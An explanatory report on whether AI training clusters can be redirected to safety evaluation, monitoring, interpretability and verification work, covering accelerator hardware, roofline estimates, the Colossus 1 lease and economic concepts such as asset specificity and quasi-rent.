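# Can AI training clusters be redirected to safety research and verification?

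## What a training cluster is and what redirecting it means

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised computer chips connected by a fast network so that they can all work on one model together. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, depend on these clusters. Redirecting a cluster means switching some or all of its chips from making models more capable to making AI safer, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, or checking what other clusters have run.

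Several recent proposals rely on redirecting compute (computing power) in this way. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues for using the time gained by slower development for safety research. Gan, an economist, asks whether the extra compute would come from customers or from the research that makes models more capable. OpenAI has already redirected resources to some extent, pausing frontier training in August 2026 and shifting resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. How much compute anyone could redirect depends first on the hardware.

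### From chip to cluster

An accelerator is a chip built to multiply matrices, the large tables of numbers that account for most of an AI model's computation. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), designed by Nvidia and others, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe both as popular for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it learns, and inference runs the trained model to produce output without changing them. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to each accelerator hold the weights and feed them to the chip.

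A server is a single machine that usually holds eight accelerators. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 such servers, or 504 accelerators. Each accelerator can send about 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its server over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, but only about 50 gigabytes a second to the rest of the cluster over a network called InfiniBand.

Newer designs extend the short-range connection across a whole rack, the tall cabinet that holds the machines. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, described in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), has 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors on 18 trays, plus nine trays of switches that link every accelerator to every other. Engineers call the network inside this fast zone the scale-up network and the network between zones the scale-out network.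 *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) treats the growth of the scale-up network as a change in how the industry builds AI systems. The size of the zone matters because training software splits a large model among accelerators that must exchange data constantly. On a cluster of eight-accelerator servers, any group larger than eight must also use the slower network, which is why *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns against comparing its results directly with those from 72-accelerator racks.

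A cluster is many servers or racks on one scale-out network. Reflection AI, a company that publishes its models' weights, describes one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trained the first version of its Beam model on 6,144 GB300 accelerators across 96 racks, using 64 of the 72 accelerators in each rack and keeping the other eight as spares for minor work. Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that its much larger Fairwater design, with sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network.

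### Pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large, fixed body of data, mostly text. At every step, each accelerator processes a slice of the data, and then all of them combine their results before continuing. One slow server therefore stalls the entire job, as *From Detection to Recovery* explains. Pretraining needs a great deal of arithmetic, a strong network and thousands of machines working properly at the same time. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days, and Reflection AI had to recover the job 103 times. Only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into steps that were kept in the finished run.

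Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes all of the user's text in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy much as training does. In the second, decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip has to fetch weights from memory for each token and uses them only once per fetch, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time idle, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Memory speed therefore limits decode speed. Ma and Patterson add that a person waiting for a reply needs it within seconds, whereas offline batch inference has no such deadline. Many safety tests can run in offline batches.

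Reinforcement learning (RL) combines training and inference. A model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software updates the weights towards higher scores. Each update changes the model, so old attempts become outdated and the model has to make new ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pretraining doesn't have this burden. Making the attempts is inference, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can take up to 70 percent of the computation when attempts run to 16,000 tokens. If the task involves using software or browsing the web, the model also needs an environment to act in. *RollArt* (2025) counts four separate workloads in this kind of RL: generation, training, environment and reward.

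Beam's main RL campaign used about 10,500 accelerators for about four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. For every accelerator that updated weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran inference, so 80 to 84 percent of the accelerators in the training run were running the model rather than training it. The service that hosted the environments ran on more than 20 other clusters in four regions, and Reflection AI also used it for evaluations. These figures come from one company and one model, and the ratio of inference to training changes with the task and the length of the attempts. The machines that run inference for RL are far less tightly coupled than those used for pretraining, so the work can be spread over several clusters and even different types of accelerator. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) aims to improve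 this arrangement.

### The layers of a cluster

A training cluster has eight layers: accelerator chips, memory, interconnect, cooling, building, power connection, software and contracts. The chips get the most attention. The layers differ in who supplies them and how easily anyone can change them later.

The manufacturer packages memory and chip together, so a buyer who later wants more memory per chip cannot simply add it. The interconnect consists of both networks, with their cables and switches. A Fairwater rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so Microsoft cools it with a closed loop of liquid. The Atlanta building has two storeys, which lets engineers stack racks above one another and shorten the cables between them. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, the Wisconsin site covers 315 acres and has three buildings totalling 1.2 million square feet. Microsoft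 chose Atlanta for its dependable grid supply and did without the usual on-site generators and battery backup for the GPUs. That saves money and also determines how much interruption a future user of the site would have to tolerate.

Software ranges from the code that splits a model across accelerators to the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. Reflection AI built its own training framework from an open-source one and serves its models for inference with a different program. Contracts determine who may use the machines, so a lease may not permit a safety test that the accelerators could run. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that many AI developers rent this infrastructure because of its upfront cost, while others run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies.

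### Measuring redirectability

Redirectability is how much of its useful work a cluster can still do after switching to another use, how soon it can do it, and how much the switch costs. One can at least try to estimate each of these.

The share of useful work retained, *r*, is the redirected cluster's output divided by that of an equally expensive cluster designed for the new use. If the redirected cluster can run 800 tests a day and the purpose-built one 1,000, *r* is 0.8. Hardware with an *r* close to 1 is fungible in that use, meaning one unit can replace another without much loss. The time to switch, *t*, runs from the decision until the new work reaches its normal speed. The cost of switching, *c*, is the cost of the move itself, including engineers' time, new cables, idle machines and any penalty for breaking a lease. It excludes the value of the old work given up, an opportunity cost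 that is often much larger.

Over a period of *T* days, the redirected cluster delivers this fraction of what the purpose-built one would have delivered from the first day:

*r* × (*T* − *t*) / *T*

In an invented example, *r* is 0.8 and frontier training pauses for 90 days. If switching takes an hour, the fraction stays at almost exactly 80 percent. If it takes 30 days, the fraction falls to 53 percent, even though the chips do the work just as well. If the pause lasted a full year, the same 30 days would lower the fraction only to 73 percent. In a short pause, switching quickly therefore matters more than having chips perfectly suited to the work.

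In one small real case, Reflection AI's records show that the company used its cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days during Beam's pretraining. A typical restart of the pretraining job took roughly an hour, with about ten minutes to get the first step running again and another fifty to return to nearly full speed. If resuming pretraining after the other work was like an ordinary restart, it took an hour after nearly 41 hours of other use, or about 2.5 percent of that time. Calculating *r* as well would require knowing what the machines produced during those 41 hours.

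### Three kinds of move

In that case the machines stayed with the same company. Moving machines to a new workload under the same owner is the simplest kind of redirection, because the contracts, the staff and most of the software stay the same. Owners do this routinely. Reflection AI's scheduler ranks every job and evicts or relocates less important ones to make room for more important ones. Microsoft says it designed Fairwater "with fungibility in mind" because training now consists of many different jobs, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists evaluation as one of them.

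Redirecting hardware to a new user is harder. If a university laboratory or government institute takes over a block of racks from an AI company, it needs a contract and has to bring or adapt its own software. If it wants to study the company's newest model, the company must also share the weights or give outsiders access to the model on its own systems. Accelerators routinely pass from one user to another in the rental market that Heim and colleagues describe, but customers there mostly bring their own models.

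Redirecting a cluster is hardest when someone else must be able to check its new use. A rival company or a foreign government may stop its own training only if it can be sure that the cluster is being used as its operator claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into two tasks. An inspector has to confirm that the declared uses of the compute took place as described, and that there were no undeclared uses.

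*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which verification would begin by distinguishing training from inference. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar regime in which companies could keep running existing models. But the distinction fits safety work poorly. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and serving it to paying customers are both inference, while some alignment research involves training models and would be restricted at sufficient scale. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a cloud company could probably tell what type of work a customer was doing and how much compute it used, but could not confirm that the customer had run a particular evaluation without access to the customer's code and data. The type of chip is also weak evidence of what a cluster is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify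 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some chips specialised for inference could probably be used for training without significant effort.

### The uses and the four premises

The candidate uses for redirected compute are these:

- Evaluation puts a model through tests of what it can do and how it behaves.
- Monitoring watches models while they work and flags dangerous conduct, a task for which OpenAI reports a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.
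- Interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations to find out how it arrives at its output, and alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue what their developers intend.
- Verification checks, for someone who does not trust the operator of a cluster, that the cluster ran what the operator says it ran.

The case for redirecting clusters to these uses rests on four premises:

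1. The hardware can do the work.
2. The move is affordable.
3. The new uses can absorb the compute.
4. The owners will make the move and keep to it.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. An owner might be willing and able to afford a long list of experiments, but have chips with too little memory or the wrong network to run them. Companies with suitable chips might be unable to pay their debts without the income those chips earn from customers. A safety team might receive 100,000 accelerators on good terms but have enough ideas, staff and test material to use only 5,000. Even if all these conditions are met, the owner may decline to start, or may start and then go back to training more capable models as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. Fast switching doesn't prevent that return, since a cluster that can stop pretraining in an hour can usually resume it just as fast.

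## How far chips and networks built for training can do other work

How well a training chip can do other work depends largely on how fast it calculates and how fast it reads its memory, and both figures are published. Training and inference need these two speeds in different proportions, and training depends far more on the network between the chips.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

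Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses it to estimate the highest speed the program can reach on a particular chip. No program can run faster than the chip's peak arithmetic rate, or faster than the memory can supply its data, so the lower of two figures sets the limit:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

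On a graph, the limit rises in a straight line with intensity and then stays flat at the peak rate, a roof-like shape that gives the model its name. The corner is the chip's balance point, the intensity above which arithmetic speed rather than memory speed sets the limit.

Nvidia's H100 is a useful example because many existing clusters use it. Nvidia's product page lists a peak of 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) in BF16, a format that stores each number in two bytes. The chip can reach that speed only with sparsity, a shortcut that skips weights set to zero, and its peak is half as high without it, according to a footnote in the data sheet (Nvidia, 2024). Developers of large models mostly train without sparsity, so the realistic peak, called the dense figure, is about 989 teraFLOPS. The chip's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes a second, so its balance point is about 295 operations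 per byte (989 divided by 3.35).

Text generation falls far short of that. For each token, the chip performs only two operations with each weight it reads, a multiplication and an addition. If each weight takes up two bytes, that is one operation per byte. This ratio rises with the number of requests in a batch, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all of them.

| Requests in the batch | Operations per byte | Highest attainable speed on an H100 | Share of dense peak |
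|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.35 teraFLOPS | 0.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 54 teraFLOPS | 5% |
| 64 | 64 | 214 teraFLOPS | 22% |
| 295 | 295 | 989 teraFLOPS | 100% |

Real systems do worse than the table suggests, partly because of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Each request has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per request. For example, a hypothetical model might have 8 billion weights, which fill 16 gigabytes, and a 1-gigabyte cache for each request. With 32 requests, the chip reads 48 gigabytes for every round of tokens and performs 512 billion operations on the weights. That is about 11 operations per byte, compared with 32 in the simple calculation. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights and 64 caches would fill it, and a batch of 295 would not fit.

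During prefill, the reading phase, a 2,000-token text gives roughly 2,000 operations per byte even when there is only one request, because each time the chip reads the weights, it uses them for all the tokens. A safety monitor that reads a long transcript and returns a one-word verdict therefore keeps a training chip's arithmetic units busy, while a test in which the model writes long answers to a few people at a time leaves most of those units idle. If nobody is waiting for the answers, the operator can use more of the units by collecting requests into large batches, as far as memory allows.

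Idle arithmetic units don't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work done. At small batch sizes, an inference chip with the same memory bandwidth as the H100 would generate text no faster. It would be cheaper, because its buyer wouldn't have paid for arithmetic units that sit unused. For text generation, the share of useful work retained, *r*, therefore depends mainly on how much memory bandwidth each cluster provides per dollar.

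### Why training needs the whole network

Pretraining is normally synchronous, so one slow server, or straggler, holds up all the others. The risk of having one grows with the size of the job. If each server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running slowly during any given step, a job on the 63-server cluster described earlier would lose time in fewer than one step in 100. A job on 27,500 servers, enough for 220,000 accelerators, would lose time in about 94 steps out of 100.

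If a cluster mixes fast and slow chips and gives each an equal share of the work, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step. An operator can give the faster chips more work, but this takes extra software, and the right balance changes with the model.

Training also moves a great deal of data. In the simplest arrangement, every accelerator holds a copy of the model and calculates a correction to each weight. For the model with 8 billion weights, the corrections total 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common method of combining them requires each accelerator to send about twice that amount, or 32 gigabytes, at every step. This takes about 0.6 seconds over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second, like the InfiniBand links in the 63-server cluster, but would take 26 seconds over an ordinary 10-gigabit office connection. Training software can hide some of the delay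 by calculating and sending at the same time, but not when the exchange takes much longer than the calculation.

Copies of a finished model that answer separate requests exchange almost nothing. A thousand-word answer takes up only a few kilobytes, and if one copy fails, the others keep running. A large model has to be spread over several chips, though, and the chips that hold one copy do need to communicate. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token is processed by only a few of the model's parts, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so any chip may need to send a token to any other. These messages are small but need to arrive quickly. Inference therefore needs a fast network only among the chips that hold one copy, which a single rack can often provide.

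A training cluster's network doesn't hinder inference, though much of the money spent on connections between racks then serves little purpose. Converting an inference cluster to training is harder. Chips on a weak network may be able to serve a model well but not train one of the same size efficiently, which is why some proposals would limit interconnect as a safeguard.

Training clusters also contain a lot of equipment for surviving failures. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company's new training system should spend over 97 percent of its time on productive work. The system does this by dropping a faulty chip, bringing in a spare and restarting from a saved copy of the model, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The 97 percent is a design target, well above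 Beam's 77 percent, though the two companies may measure productive time differently. Independent safety tests need much less of this protection, because the operator can rerun a failed test.

RL's hardware needs fall between those of pretraining and inference. The machines that generate attempts, at least 80 percent of those in Beam's main campaign, don't have to finish at the same time, but they need new weights after each update. Sending 16 gigabytes of weights to a copy of the model takes about 13 seconds over the 10-gigabit connection, which is tolerable if updates are several minutes apart but too slow if they come every second. The accelerators that calculate the updates still need a training network. Google puts RL closer to inference. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends the company's new inference chip, the TPU 8i, for both.

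### General GPUs

Current accelerators range from GPUs that can run almost any parallel program to chips that can run only one model. The H100 is at the general end, and Nvidia sells it for training, inference, data analysis and scientific computing, including genome sequencing. The same chip can evaluate a model, monitor its output, retrain it, or record and alter its internal calculations for interpretability research. Switching an H100 cluster to any of these uses mainly requires changing the software.

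An operator can also divide an H100 into as many as seven isolated parts with about 10 gigabytes of memory each, which suits a team running many experiments on small models. Dividing chips doesn't help with a frontier model, which needs the memory of many whole chips.

Newer GPUs calculate much faster, but their memory speed has not kept pace. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations a second) in a four-bit format, with 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Each four-bit weight takes up half a byte, so generating text takes four operations per byte read for each request in the batch. On those figures, the R200 needs about 568 requests in a batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, nearly twice as many as the H100 needs with two-byte weights. It also reads memory more than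 six times as fast, so it can produce far more text with most of its arithmetic units idle than the H100 can with all of its units busy.

### Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i

TPUs are less general than GPUs, though programmers can still run many kinds of model on them. With its eighth generation, announced in April 2026, Google split the line into a training chip, the TPU 8t, and an inference chip, the TPU 8i. According to ServeTheHome, which covered the company's talk at the Hot Chips conference, Google didn't want to devote chip area and power to circuits that only training or only inference would use.

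Either chip can do the other's work. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, say that both support the whole process of developing and running a model. We would especially expect this of the training chip, because training includes a forward pass, which processes input much as prefill does. The chips' specifications show what Google gave up in each design.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | 8t compared with 8i |
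|---|---|---|---|
| Peak four-bit arithmetic | 12.6 petaFLOPS | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 25% more |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | 24% less |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 25% less |
| Fast memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB | 67% less |
| Longest route among 1,024 chips | 16 hops | 7 hops | 9 hops more |

The difference in hops comes from the wiring. Google connects TPU 8t chips in a 3D torus, a grid in which each row, column and stack closes into a ring. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message between the two most distant chips travels halfway around a ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. A torus works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as they do in much of training, but badly when an MoE model sends tokens to chips across the whole network. The 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, which has more direct links between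 distant groups of chips.

Whether a TPU 8t serves a model more slowly than a TPU 8i depends on the model and the kind of request. If a small model fits on one chip and memory speed sets the limit, the 8t should generate text about 24 percent more slowly. For long inputs with short answers, arithmetic speed matters more, and the 8t could be as much as 25 percent faster. Its disadvantage should be largest for a big MoE model that must answer users quickly, because its longer network routes and smaller on-chip memory add delay. By the roofline calculation, the 8t needs batches of about 483 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 294 for the 8i.

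These are estimates from specifications, and nobody has yet published an independent test of either chip. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud still listed both as "coming soon". Google has not published their prices, so it isn't possible to calculate *r*, which compares clusters of equal cost. The 24 percent is a difference per chip, and the difference at equal cost could be smaller or larger depending on the prices.

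Google's previous-generation chip, Ironwood, gives some reason for optimism. Google built it for both training and inference, and the 8t has only 11.5 percent less memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*. Tom's Hardware also reports that the hardware research firm SemiAnalysis tested Ironwood in September 2026 with a 397-billion-parameter model and found that it delivered 50.4 percent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 when each user received 20 tokens a second. A chip with slightly less bandwidth than Ironwood would still be useful for inference. However, the test covered only one model at one speed, and tokens per dollar depend on what Google charges.

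Google has since added the TPU 8tx to the range, which puts the 8t training chip on the Boardfly network for confidential inference and small-scale training. Google claims latency as low as half that of the ordinary 8t but doesn't make clear how it measured this. If the claim is correct, the network accounts for much of the 8t's disadvantage in serving. Latency matters much less for an evaluation that runs overnight, so the loss for offline safety tests is probably closer to the 24 percent suggested by bandwidth than to half.

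The 8tx is a new system with different wiring and host processors, so an owner of installed 8t pods doesn't gain its advantages. Its confidentiality features might let outside safety testers run a company's model without being able to copy the weights. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the system checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. Google has not yet published the details a customer would need to confirm this independently.

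A TPU 8t cluster would best suit alignment research that involves training large models, since Google can join 9,600 of the chips in one fast zone. An 8i zone has at most 1,024 active chips, but the 8i should do better at long-answer evaluations and at generating attempts for RL. Researchers whose code assumes Nvidia hardware may have to adapt it for either chip. Google supports PyTorch, the framework many of them use, but in April Gupta and Mugazambi described its native TPU version as a preview.

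### Chips with one model wired in

The HC1, from the Canadian start-up Taalas, is at the other end of the range. Its circuits contain the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. Taalas claims that it generates around 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. An H100 running the same 8 billion weights at two bytes each could generate at most about 210, because it has to read all 16 gigabytes for every token. This comparison somewhat overstates the HC1's advantage, since Taalas compresses the weights and accepts some loss of quality. Google has reportedly worked on a similar design called Frozen, which is not among the TPUs that Google Cloud listed in November 2026.

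A chip like this could do a few safety jobs very cheaply, such as screening large numbers of conversations for obvious misuse, grading simple test answers, or producing attacks for testing other models. It couldn't run a newer model for evaluation, or even the uncompressed version of its own. Taalas allows customers to adjust the model with small sets of extra weights, called adapters, but nobody can retrain the weights in the circuits. Interpretability researchers need to read and change values in the middle of the calculation, and they could do so only where the designers had provided access.

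Once attackers find an input that fools a fixed monitor, the operator can try to correct the fault with an adapter or add a second monitor, but can't change the underlying model. No frontier training cluster consists of chips with a fixed model, so they don't limit what owners could redirect today. They would matter if companies began to meet a large part of customer demand with them, because that computing power could never move to research on new models.

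### Colossus 1

Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1, one of the world's largest training clusters, in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok AI models. The site had 100,000 GPUs when reporters from ServeTheHome toured it, and xAI later more than doubled that number. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later took over xAI. In May 2026, it leased the entire cluster to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, and the cluster's main workload changed.

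According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the agreement covered more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, all due "within the month". Anthropic already trained and ran its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, so it didn't have to adapt them to an unfamiliar chip. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing provided for reduced fees while capacity ramped up in May and June. If the companies kept to these plans, the switching time, *t*, was between a few weeks and two months. Neither company has published the cluster's output before and after the move, so *r* is unknown.

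Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, which relies largely on a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, attributes SpaceX's decision to give up the cluster to its mixture of chips. The cluster had roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In synchronous training the faster GB200s would have to wait for the others, whereas inference can run separate copies of a model on each type of chip. The article also reports that xAI moved its core training from Colossus 1, which it calls Grok's original cluster, to a newer site. This undercuts the article's headline, which claims that xAI couldn't use the cluster to train Grok.

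A rough calculation suggests that mixing chip types did limited harm. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the two calculate at the same speed, so only the 20,000 GB200s among the 220,000 chips were mismatched. If a GB200 calculates two and a half times as fast as an H100, the whole cluster could do the work of 250,000 H100s. If every chip ran at the pace of the slowest, it would do the work of 220,000, a loss of 12 percent. Differences in memory and networking could add to that loss, but xAI could also have left out the GB200s and trained on the other 200,000 chips. That is more than 30 times as many accelerators as Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam.

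Mirae's argument relies on a much lower utilisation rate, 11 percent. That figure covers all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs, less than half of which were in Colossus 1, but Tom's Hardware applies it to Colossus 1 and concludes that 89 percent of the cluster's computing power was going to waste. Palazzolo, in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, got the figure from a person who had seen an internal xAI memo, which Business Insider had reported on earlier.

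Using 11 percent of 500,000 chips equals 55,000 fully used chips. Even if Colossus 1 had contributed none of them, the other 280,000 chips would have averaged only about 20 percent, counting every chip equally, so the mix of chips in Memphis can't explain that low average. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, points to poorly optimised software, which would have slowed xAI's work at any site.

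The 11 percent is model FLOPs utilisation, the fraction of peak arithmetic that goes into a model's own calculations, not the share of chips in use. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors had difficulty getting above 40 percent, so that is a fairer standard than 100. Training also comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results. By the roofline calculation, an H100 generating text for 16 requests at a time reaches 5 percent at best. If the memo included chips that were serving Grok to users or generating attempts for RL, they would have lowered the average even while busy.

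The newer cluster, Colossus 2, explains more. According to SemiAnalysis, work on it started in March 2025, and by late August it had enough cooling equipment for about 110,000 GB200s. Mirae reports that xAI moved its main training runs there, so it could do without the old cluster. But instead of letting a competitor have the old cluster, xAI could have used it to serve more Grok customers, if there had been enough of them, or for any kind of research, including safety research.

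SpaceX's need for revenue helps explain its choice of tenant. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, xAI was losing about $6 billion a year by Mirae's estimate, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. The deal later grew to include GB200s at Colossus 2, according to HotHardware. Mirae had described that site as uniform and well suited to training, so SpaceX was also renting out good training hardware, which is the strongest evidence against the view that it leased Colossus 1 because the chips were fit only for inference. Most likely, SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had Colossus 2, Anthropic's money made leasing attractive, and Colossus 1's mixture of chips was part of the reason SpaceX leased that cluster first.

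Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 shows that the owner of a very large training cluster can hand it over for inference within months, even to another company. Evaluation is also inference, so Anthropic could have run safety tests on the same GPUs, but it announced that the new capacity would go to Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers.

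## Which parts of a cluster keep their value in another use

When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, the GPUs stayed in Memphis on the same network and power supply, and only the user and the workload changed. The deal would have been worth far less if Anthropic had had to move the 220,000 GPUs to another building. How much value a cluster keeps in a new use depends partly on which components have to stay together. Economists studied this question long before AI, mostly by looking at factories.

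### Capital built for a plan

Capital, in economics, means the buildings, machines and inventories that a firm uses to produce things. Lachmann (1956), in *Capital and Its Structure*, treated capital as a set of different things that firms combine. He objected to the many economic models that add it up into a single quantity, as if one kind of capital could become another when demand changed. He argued that each combination reflects its owner's production plan, within the limits of technology. Two firms in the same industry may build different combinations because they expect different futures. In a preface he wrote in 1977, Lachmann added that a bad investment can harm more than its owner, because assets elsewhere in the economy depend on it.

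The switches between a training cluster's racks lose most of their value if the owner stops pretraining and runs evaluations on one rack at a time.

Owners have the most freedom to choose a cluster's design before they build it. Economists call such capital "putty-clay" because a firm can shape it like putty at the planning stage, but it hardens like clay once installed. The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen built a growth model on this idea in 1959. A cluster buyer with a fixed budget can choose chips with more memory and a cheaper network, or the reverse, but either choice is hard to undo after delivery.

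A buyer can pay more for equipment that is easier to convert to other uses. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) mentions a car plant whose owner paid 10 or 15 percent extra for machine tools that workers could easily reconfigure. Ramey and Shapiro expect even flexible equipment to lose some value when its owner has to change its use. Microsoft made a similar choice when it designed Fairwater for many kinds of job. Google gave up some flexibility when it split its TPUs into a training chip and an inference chip.

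### Asset specificity

Asset specificity is the economists' term for how hard it is to move an asset to other uses and other users without losing productive value (Williamson 1988, *The Logic of Economic Organization*). An asset may have only one use but many possible users, or many uses but only one permitted user.

In his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, lists six forms of specificity. All of them occur in AI clusters:

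- Physical specificity comes from an asset's design. A chip with one model wired into its circuits is an extreme case.
- Site specificity ties an asset to a place, as with a power connection.
- Human specificity lies in skills that are worth more in one job than in others, such as an engineer's knowledge of one company's training software.
- Dedicated assets are ordinary equipment that a supplier bought for one large customer. A cloud company that builds a data centre for a single AI developer may have nobody else to fill it if the developer leaves.
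- Brand-name capital is a reputation that has value only in connection with certain products.
- Temporal specificity ties value to a moment. A safety test that finishes the day after a model's release is worth much less than one that finishes the day before.

Railway equipment shows why it matters whether an asset is tied to an industry or to a single firm. Williamson cites a study by Thomas Palay of the extra-large rail cars that carried auto parts in the United States. Any automaker could use the rail cars, but the racks that held the parts in place fitted only one automaker's parts. Railways at first owned both, but problems arose over the racks, and the automakers came to own most of them.

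An H100 keeps much of its value in another use because almost any AI company can use it. A company's training framework and internal test tools are more specific to that company, so they keep less. Williamson argued that firms tend to own assets specialized to their work and rent general-purpose ones. If he is right, AI companies should rent accelerators from one another quite freely but keep their own software, and this is broadly what they do.

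Specificity can also grow after a deal begins. A university laboratory might choose among several cloud companies at the start, then spend a year adapting its experiments to one company's chips. When the contract comes up for renewal, its staff know that system well, and the other companies are no longer equally good alternatives. Williamson describes this as a change from bidding among many parties to exchange among a few. Owners can limit specificity by choosing more standard designs, though he notes that this usually sacrifices some performance.

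### Quasi-rent

Quasi-rent puts a price on being locked in. It is what an asset earns in its present use above what it would earn in its next-best use:

quasi-rent = (income now − running cost now) − (income in next-best use − running cost there)

The asset's purchase price does not appear in the formula, because the owner has already paid it whichever use comes next.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain quasi-rent with the example of a printing press. A publisher pays the press's owner $5,500 a day, and the press costs $1,500 a day to run, which leaves $4,000. If the owner moved it elsewhere, it would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The $3,000 difference is its quasi-rent. A second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, so the owner could switch to that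 publisher and lose only $2,000 a day.

Once the press is in place, the first publisher could exploit this gap by claiming to be short of money and offering only slightly more than $3,500. The owner would still do better to accept than to change customers, even though the new price no longer covers the cost of the investment. Economists call this hold-up. Klein and colleagues add that the press's owner can do the same to the publisher, for example by inventing breakdowns to justify a higher price when the publisher has no other press available.

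The same calculation applies to an accelerator with two possible uses. In an invented example, an AI company pays $60 a day to use it for training, and a research institute would pay $40 a day for evaluation. Running it costs $15 a day in both cases.

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Income per day | $60 | $40 |
| Running cost per day | $15 | $15 |
| Left for the owner | $45 | $25 |

The quasi-rent is $20 a day. If the institute withdraws and the only alternative is to remove the chip and sell it for the equivalent of $5 a day, the same chip's quasi-rent doubles to $40.

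For a cluster of 100,000 such accelerators, the $20 gap comes to $2 million a day. The owner would lose that much income by redirecting the cluster unless a government or donor made up the difference. This gap is different from *r*, the share of useful work retained. An accelerator might run evaluations as well as any machine on the market, with an *r* of 1, and still have a large quasi-rent because evaluation customers pay less. A cluster's high earnings from training therefore don't show that its hardware is unsuitable for safety work.

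Hold-up would be a problem for safety researchers as well as owners. If an institute built its whole testing system around one company's cluster, the company could raise the price or delay access shortly before a deadline, and the institute might not be able to enforce a contract in time. Klein and colleagues point out that a party can use delay during a lawsuit to bargain for better terms, and that people who fear such delay spend money on standby facilities or avoid specialised investments.

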